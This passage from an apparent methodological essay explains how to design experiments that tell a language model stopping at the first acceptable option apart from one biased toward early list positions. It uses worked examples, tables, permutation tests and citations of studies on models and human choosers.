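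A chooser that reads every option and adds 3 points to whatever is in slot 1 is harder to detect. In slot 1, B scores 10 and beats A's 9, but C scores only 8, so this chooser never takes C, D or E. It also takes slot 1 in exactly 40% of lists, when A or B is there. In effect, the bonus sets a standard of 6 for slot 1 alone, because any option worth more than 6 beats A from there. The list C-B-A-D-E distinguishes this chooser from a satisficer, as it did the biased scorer in the first section, because this chooser takes A and the satisficer takes B.

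Now suppose the five slots carry bonuses of 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5 and 0. Each slot is worth 2.5 points more than the next, and B is worth only 2 points less than A, so B beats A whenever it comes before A. This chooser therefore matches the satisficer unless another option outscores both A and B. In the order C-D-E-B-A, C scores 15, against 9.5 for B and 9 for A, so this chooser takes C where the satisficer takes B.

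| Chooser | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 | Takes A | Takes B | Takes C, D or E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Blind a quarter of the time | 40% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Bonus of 3 for slot 1 | 40% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Falling bonuses | 62.5% | 28.3% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 0% | 42.5% | 31.7% | 25.8% |

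The chooser with the first-slot bonus gives the satisficer's answer in 70% of the 120 possible orders, and the one with falling bonuses does so in 74%. With these values, no set of slot bonuses can match the satisficer in every order, and four orders are enough to prove it: B-A-C-D-E, C-B-A-D-E, C-D-B-A-E and C-D-E-B-A. The satisficer takes B in all four. In the first three, A comes immediately after B and is worth 2 points more, so a chooser with slot bonuses takes B only if the bonus for B's slot is more than 2 points larger than the next slot's. Adding these three differences, the bonus for slot 1 must exceed the bonus for slot 4 by more than 6. But in the last order C is in slot 1 and B is in slot 4, and C is worth only 2 points less than B, so the chooser would take C.

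The proof works only if the experimenter knows how much the chooser values each option. Suppose the chooser values A at 7.1 and B at 7, and the five positions, from first to last, add bonuses of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Then whichever of A and B comes first wins, C never scores above 5.8, and the answers match the satisficer's in all 120 orders. This chooser compares every option, has no standard, and lets position settle a near-tie, but reordering the options can't distinguish it from the satisficer.

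Web search has a similar confound, because people click more on results near the top of the page. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell, Zoeter and colleagues (2008) altered the rankings of a major search engine and compared four explanations of the resulting clicks. Simple position models, including one in which some users click on the first result whatever it is, fitted poorly. A "cascade" model, in which users read from the top and leave at the first worthwhile result, best explained the position bias in the early ranks. Experimenters have therefore been able to distinguish a stopping rule from a blind preference for the first position in human readers.

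### What each manipulation can rule out

The next table gives the predictions for seven changes to the task. The user asks for the best option in all but the last. The final column lists choosers that could still be mistaken for a satisficer.

| Change to the task | Prediction from stopping at the first acceptable option | Prediction from position bias | Who can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an unacceptable option first (C-B-A-D-E) | B | A or C, for the three biased choosers in the first table | The near-tie chooser |
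| Put a far better option after the first acceptable one | No change | A switch to the better option, unless the bias is enormous | A chooser that considers only the first few options |
| Leave only one acceptable option | The same choice in every order | A continuing order effect if the bias is blind or steep | The first-slot bonus and the near-tie chooser |
| Raise the stated minimum to 8, or lower it to 4 | Always A, or else A, B and C equally often | No change | A chooser that discards what falls short and then favours early slots |
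| Move the labels to other options | No change | No change, whereas label bias follows the labels | Every position-biased chooser |
| Ask the model to start from the bottom | The last acceptable option in the list | No change | A chooser that overrates whatever it considers first |
| Tell the model to take the first acceptable option | The satisficer's pattern | The satisficer's pattern, if the model can follow the instruction | Everyone, since this checks the experiment itself |

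The unacceptable option in the first slot should fall only just short of the standard. If E, worth 1, is first, as in E-B-A-C-D, the chooser with falling bonuses takes B, as the satisficer does. If C is first instead, the chooser with falling bonuses takes C, while the satisficer still takes B.

The experimenter also needs to know which options are acceptable. In the model of Aguiar and colleagues, choices from every pair and every group of three are enough to identify them, provided that any option may be the first one inspected. With five options, that means ten pairs and ten groups of three, each in several orders. An option is acceptable if the chooser takes it at least some of the time from every menu that contains it. The near-tie chooser would pass this test too, because it sometimes takes B even when A is available.

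Varying the number of acceptable options helps only if the experimenter looks beyond the first slot. Suppose C's value rises to 6.5, so that three options are acceptable. The satisficer now takes slot 1 in 60% of lists, and so does the biased chooser, because its bonus of 3 for slot 1 raises C's score there to 9.5. But the satisficer takes slots 2 to 5 in 30%, 10%, 0% and 0% of lists, while the biased chooser takes each of them in 10%.

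Widening the gap between A and B while keeping both acceptable also helps separate early stopping from position bias. If A is worth 12 instead of 9, a first-slot bonus of 3 no longer lifts B above it, but a satisficer still takes whichever comes first. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that position bias in the models it studied had most of its effect when two options were close in utility, as a first-slot bonus would cause it to. A satisficer could produce the same pattern if the widely separated pairs more often contained one unacceptable option, so the experimenter has to check that both options in each pair are good enough.

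### Changing the stated standard

An experimenter can tell the model that options worth at least 6 meet the minimum requirement, then ask for the best one. A maximiser ignores the minimum because A exceeds it. If a satisficer adopts the minimum as its own standard, raising it to 8 removes the order effect, and lowering it to 4 leads the satisficer to start taking C.

A biased chooser might read the whole list, discard everything below the minimum and apply the falling bonuses to the rest. With a minimum of 6, this chooser matches the satisficer in every order, since only A and B remain. Lowering the minimum to 4 distinguishes the two. In C-A-B-D-E, the satisficer takes C, but the biased chooser scores C at 15 and A at 16.5, so it takes A.

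If changing the minimum has no effect, the model may still be satisficing by its own standard. This manipulation can therefore support the satisficing account more easily than it can refute it.

### Labels, reading order and controls

Moving the labels isolates label bias, but it cannot separate position bias from early stopping. Either one could explain why the preference for early places in *Overwhelmed by Choice* remained when the numbering was reversed.

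A model can favor certain slots and certain letters at the same time. In their test with 12 identically described options, Khan and Logesh also assigned letters to slots at random. For Laya, 21.6% of the average probability would have had to move to make the slots equal, and 12.5% to make the letters equal. With the alternative layout, which hides the order of the options, these figures fell to 2.0% and 6.2%. Hiding the order therefore nearly removed the slot preference but left about half of the letter preference.

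A satisficer told to start from the bottom should reverse its slot shares, taking slot 5 most often and slot 1 never. In A-B-C-D-E, it would take B instead of A. A bonus attached to a place on the page should not move. In Hou and Tang's puzzle experiments, described earlier, models changed their answers when told to search in a different order. But a model might overrate whichever option it considers first, and that bias would also follow the instruction.

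In the last manipulation, the experimenter tells the model to go down the list and take the first option worth at least 6. This is a positive control, a condition in which the effect should appear if the experiment can detect it. A model that misreads the values or loses its place may fail to produce the satisficer's pattern even when told to satisfice, and in that case the absence of the pattern in the main experiment is weak evidence against satisficing. In a second control, the experimenter tells the model to compare all the options before answering, and measures how much order effect remains when the instructions forbid stopping early.

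### Tail replacement

In tail replacement, the experimenter keeps everything up to and including the first acceptable option and changes only what follows. Take the list C-B-D-E-X, where B is the first acceptable option and X is a placeholder. The table shows the choices when X is a poor option worth 2, when X is A with its usual value of 9, and when X is worth 900.

| Chooser | X worth 2 | X worth 9 | X worth 900 |
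|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | B | B | B |
| Maximiser | B | X | X |
| Blind a quarter of the time | C 25%, B 75% | C 25%, X 75% | C 25%, X 75% |
| Bonus of 3 for slot 1 | C | X | X |
| Falling bonuses | C | C | X |
| Near-tie chooser | B | B | X |
| Better of the first two options | B | B | B |

The near-tie chooser treats a value of 9 as 7.1, so a 9 is not enough to expose it, but a 900 is because no modest bonus can make up the difference. The only imitator left in the table is the chooser that considers just the first two options, and its choice of D from E-D-C-B-A shows that it has no standard. Tail replacement therefore works best together with an unacceptable opening, because replacing the tail shows that later options have no influence, and the unacceptable opening shows that earlier options had to pass a test.

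The far better option should also appear at the top of some lists. If the model doesn't choose it even there, the model has not identified it as better, so failing to choose it at the bottom is not evidence of early stopping.

Strictly, a satisficer's choice should not change when the tail does. A language model probably can't meet that standard, because any change to the prompt can slightly shift its computation. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured such shifts in Jev, a commercial decision model. They gave it a text to classify and two labels, the right one and its strongest rival, then added a third. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made nearly 300,000 calls to the model.

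Every kind of added label changed the odds between the original two labels. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically changed them by a factor of about 1.2. On the closer questions in one set about banking, Jev's top choice changed 14% to 16% of the time when most kinds of label were added, and 31% when the added label was a paraphrase of the wrong answer. Those percentages include ordinary variation between runs.

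The position of the new label mattered when it resembled one of the others. A paraphrase of the wrong answer changed the odds by a factor of about 1.8 when it came first and 1.4 when it came last. If an earlier option was acceptable, a strict stopping rule predicts that a paraphrase placed last would not change the odds. Jev scores all the labels together, so it is not surprising that it departs from this rule.

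A tail-replacement experiment therefore needs a control in which one poor late option replaces another. If this control changes 5% of answers and inserting a far better option also changes 5%, the better option's value had no visible effect. If inserting the better option changes 60% of answers, its value did affect the model's choices.

### Measuring noise before order

The analysis starts with repeats of the same list, because a model may give different answers to identical prompts. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which examines how models choose between pairs of texts, reports that GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day. An experimenter who had tested a different order in each run might have mistaken this difference for an order effect.

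Repeats should therefore be mixed in with the other lists. Rajput and colleagues shuffled all their calls together and ran the original two-label questions again at the end to check for drift. They also corrected for noise. Let ΔL be the change in the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities, after a third label is added. Let n<sub>2</sub> and n<sub>3</sub> be the differences between repeats of the two-label and three-label questions. For each question they calculated

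y = ΔL² − (n<sub>2</sub>² + n<sub>3</sub>²)/2.

Noise makes ΔL² too large on average, even if the real change is zero. The squared difference between two repeats contains twice the noise of a single run, so the correction subtracts half the sum of the two squared repeat differences. For example, a change of 0.3 with repeat differences of 0.2 gives 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05, or a corrected change of about 0.22. The figure for a single question is unreliable, so the researchers averaged y over many questions. An experimenter who can see only the final choices can make an equivalent comparison between how often the answer changes across orders and how often it changes across repeats of one order.

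### Balancing the orders

Two orders per question are too few. In the main test by Khan and Logesh, two random orders revealed only 56% of the five-option questions on which Laya's answer was unstable, while four revealed 92%. A satisficer with two acceptable options would be about as hard to detect, because its answer would change half the time across two random orders and 87.5% of the time across four.

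Rotating a single list leaves A ahead of B in four lists out of five. Rotating the reversed list as well corrects this imbalance. The ten resulting lists put each option in each slot twice, and each member of a pair comes before the other in five lists. The satisficer therefore chooses A from five lists and B from the other five.

In these ten lists, it chooses the first through fifth slots 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 0% of the time. Under full shuffling, the expected shares would be 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%. Experimenters should therefore calculate each account's predictions for the lists they actually used.

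### A permutation test within each question

The next step is to test whether slots affect choices at all, using a permutation test in the statistical sense, which shuffles the recorded answers instead of the options. Khan and Logesh used one to test whether Laya's accuracy varied by slot, shuffling the results within each question 2,000 times. A version that uses choices instead of accuracy works even when a question has no correct answer.

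The satisficer's ten answers to the balanced lists were five As and five Bs, and the chosen option was in slot 1 four times. If order had no effect, any of these answers would be equally likely to go with any of the ten lists. So we reassign the answers to the lists at random and count how often an answer matches the option in slot 1 of its list. The average count is two. Of the 252 ways to assign five As and five Bs, 20 give a count of four, the highest possible. The p-value, the probability of a count at least this high if order has no effect, is 20/252, or 0.079.

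One question with ten lists therefore cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even with a perfect satisficer, but two such questions together give a p-value of 0.006. A maximiser answers A all ten times, so shuffling its answers changes nothing. Shuffling within each question matters because some options are more popular than others, and mixing answers from different questions would confuse popularity with position. If the experimenter repeated each list, the shuffle should keep the answers from the same list together.

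A small p-value shows that position affects choices, but not why. In *Being in the Right Place*, Harris, Novarese and Wilson (2018) randomised the order of new economics papers in email alerts and tracked what economists downloaded. The randomisation established that position affected downloads. The researchers rejected three common explanations, including fatigue, but further tests based on individual users' behaviour did not rule out three subtler ones.

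### Comparing two models on new lists

To compare the explanations directly, the experimenter can write each as a formula for the probability of every answer. A stopping model needs some allowance for slips, or a single unexpected answer would refute it. If ε is the slip rate and slips fall evenly on five options,

P(i) = (1 − ε) × [1 if i is the first acceptable option, otherwise 0] + ε/5.

The rival model adds a slot bonus to each option's value:

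P(i) = exp(βv<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>s(i)</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(βv<sub>k</sub> + b<sub>s(k)</sub>).

Here v<sub>i</sub> is the value of option i, b<sub>s(i)</sub> is the bonus for its slot, and β sets how strongly value affects the choice. *The Order-Dependent Luce Model* gives a more general version in which an option's utility depends on its place in the order and its chance of being chosen is proportional to that utility.

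The experimenter fits both models to some of the lists, then, without refitting them, calculates the probability each assigns to the answers on the remaining lists. The model that assigns the higher probability is the better explanation. Holding lists back matters because the value-plus-position model has more parameters and could fit the original lists better by fitting their noise.

Most lists contribute little to this comparison, so it is worth choosing ones on which the two models predict different answers. With a slip rate of 5%, the stopping model gives its predicted answer a probability of 0.96 and each other answer 0.01. On the list C-B-A-D-E, the stopping model predicts B, but a chooser with a first-slot bonus of 3 and the same slip rate would take B with a probability of 0.01, so one answer of B favours stopping by 96 to 1. If half of all answers were slips, that ratio would fall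 to 6 to 1. On A-B-C-D-E, both models predict A, so the answer doesn't distinguish between them.

Testing new orders of the same options may still not separate early stopping from position bias. If the experimenter fits the values as well as the bonuses, the result can be the near-tie chooser, which matches the satisficer in every order. The held-back lists should therefore include some with new options at the end. A near-tie model fitted to the original five options would fail if the final option were worth 900.

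### Lessons from fitting satisficing to people

*A Satisficing Choice Model* reports a similar comparison in people. The experiment recorded participants' searches as well as their choices, and a satisficing model predicted held-out choices better than a standard multinomial logit, a model of noisy maximising.

Sandorf and Campbell (2019), in *Accommodating satisficing behaviour in stated choice experiments*, had no record of how people searched. In their study, 343 people in the Republic of Ireland each made 12 choices between two packs of chicken breasts, with the option of buying neither. The researchers assumed that people looked at the left-hand pack first, then repeated the analysis assuming they looked at the right-hand pack first. They checked each person's choices against 944 possible standards, such as "Irish" or "Irish and no more than €4".

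Only 14% of people followed at least one of these standards through all 12 choices. Within blocks of four choices, 52% to 58% did. Some people may have changed their standards partway through, but a shorter record is also more likely to fit one of 944 rules by chance. Sandorf and Campbell acknowledge that short records make satisficing harder to identify.

Adding the satisficing rules to a logit model improved its log-likelihood, a measure of fit, from −3,553 to −3,223. But a logit with no satisficing and two groups of maximisers with different tastes reached −3,014, though it had more parameters. One of those groups strongly preferred Irish chicken, and its estimated share of the maximisers fell from 19% to 12% when the researchers added the satisficing rules. Someone who always takes the first Irish pack and someone who loves Irish chicken will often make the same choice, so both explanations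 probably fit some of the same people.

A position term can compete with a stopping rule in the same way. The logit part of the model included a bonus for the first pack. The estimated bonus was close to zero at first, but became clearly negative when the model let people's standards change every four choices. The stopping rules probably accounted for many of the choices that favoured the first pack, leaving the logit to explain those that did not. An experimenter who fits the two together should therefore not read the position term as a separate measurement of position bias.

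### What averaging over orders removes

Averaging answers over every order, a common way to correct for position bias, is unsuitable for a test of satisficing because it removes the satisficing signal along with the bias. The satisficer takes A in half of the orders and B in the other half, so its average is the same as that of a chooser that reads everything, regards A and B as equal and tosses a coin. Averaging is reasonable when the aim is to find out which option a model favours overall.

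Voting can be even more misleading. The satisficer votes for A in four of the five rotations of A-B-C-D-E, and for B in four of the five rotations of E-D-C-B-A. Each result looks like a firm preference, but the winner depends entirely on which list the experimenter started from.

Voting also doesn't necessarily make answers more accurate. Khan and Logesh combined Laya's answers across orders, weighted by confidence. This used about four times as much computation, but accuracy rose only from 69.1% to 69.7%. Most of the errors were the same in every order.

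*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* separates the pairs on which a model chose the same text in both orders from those on which position decided the choice. Across 27 runs, position decided between 8% and 84% of pairs, with a median of 40%. This split keeps more information than an average over both orders. A model that always took the first text would show no preference in the average, but all its pairs would fall into the second group. Pairs in which a satisficer found both texts acceptable would also fall into that group, so the split can show an order effect but not whether satisficing or position bias caused it.

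Corrections that estimate a fixed effect for each position can also go wrong if users were following a stopping rule. Search engines use these corrections when they learn from clicks, assuming that each rank has its own chance of being seen. *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation* (2020) tested one such correction on simulated clicks. It worked much less well when the simulated users read from the top and each click depended on the one before. The safest approach is to keep each answer with the list that produced it and average only afterwards.

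### What remains unidentified

An experimenter can't tell from a satisficer's choices which of two acceptable options it would rank higher, so they have to learn the values another way, such as by giving each option an explicit score or asking the model to rate the options one at a time.

Ratings made in isolation may not match the judgements a model makes when it sees the whole list. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label. This made each label's score independent of the other labels, but the highest-scoring label was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from a list. Writing an explicit score beside each option avoids this problem, but makes the task less like an ordinary request.

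Even when the scores are known, no change to the list can distinguish a satisficer from a chooser that treats all options above 6 as almost equally good, including one worth 900, and lets a tiny position bonus decide between them. That chooser's position bias only breaks ties between acceptable options, which is how Rubinstein and Salant's theorem describes satisficing.

Adaptive standards are a bigger problem, because they can make a satisficer look like a maximiser. Suppose a model reads the whole list and sets its aspiration level at two-thirds of the best value in it. With A worth 9, the level is 6, and the model takes B, the first option worth at least that much. If the last option is worth 900, the level rises to 600, so the model rejects B and takes the last option, as a maximiser would. People searching in sequence could not set their standard this way before seeing the last option,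 but a language model processes the whole list before it answers. If a model still chooses B when a far better option comes later, that is good evidence that it is, in effect, stopping early. If it switches, the experimenter can reject a fixed standard but not every adaptive one.

*Adaptive stochastic search* (Aguiar and Kimya, 2019) models a satisficer whose threshold may differ from one set of options to another. This flexibility means the model can reproduce behaviour that standard models of noisy maximising rule out, such as choosing an option more often after another is added to the list. To test adaptive satisficing, the experimenter has to state beforehand how the threshold will depend on the options, for example that it will be two-thirds of the best value, and then check that prediction on new lists.
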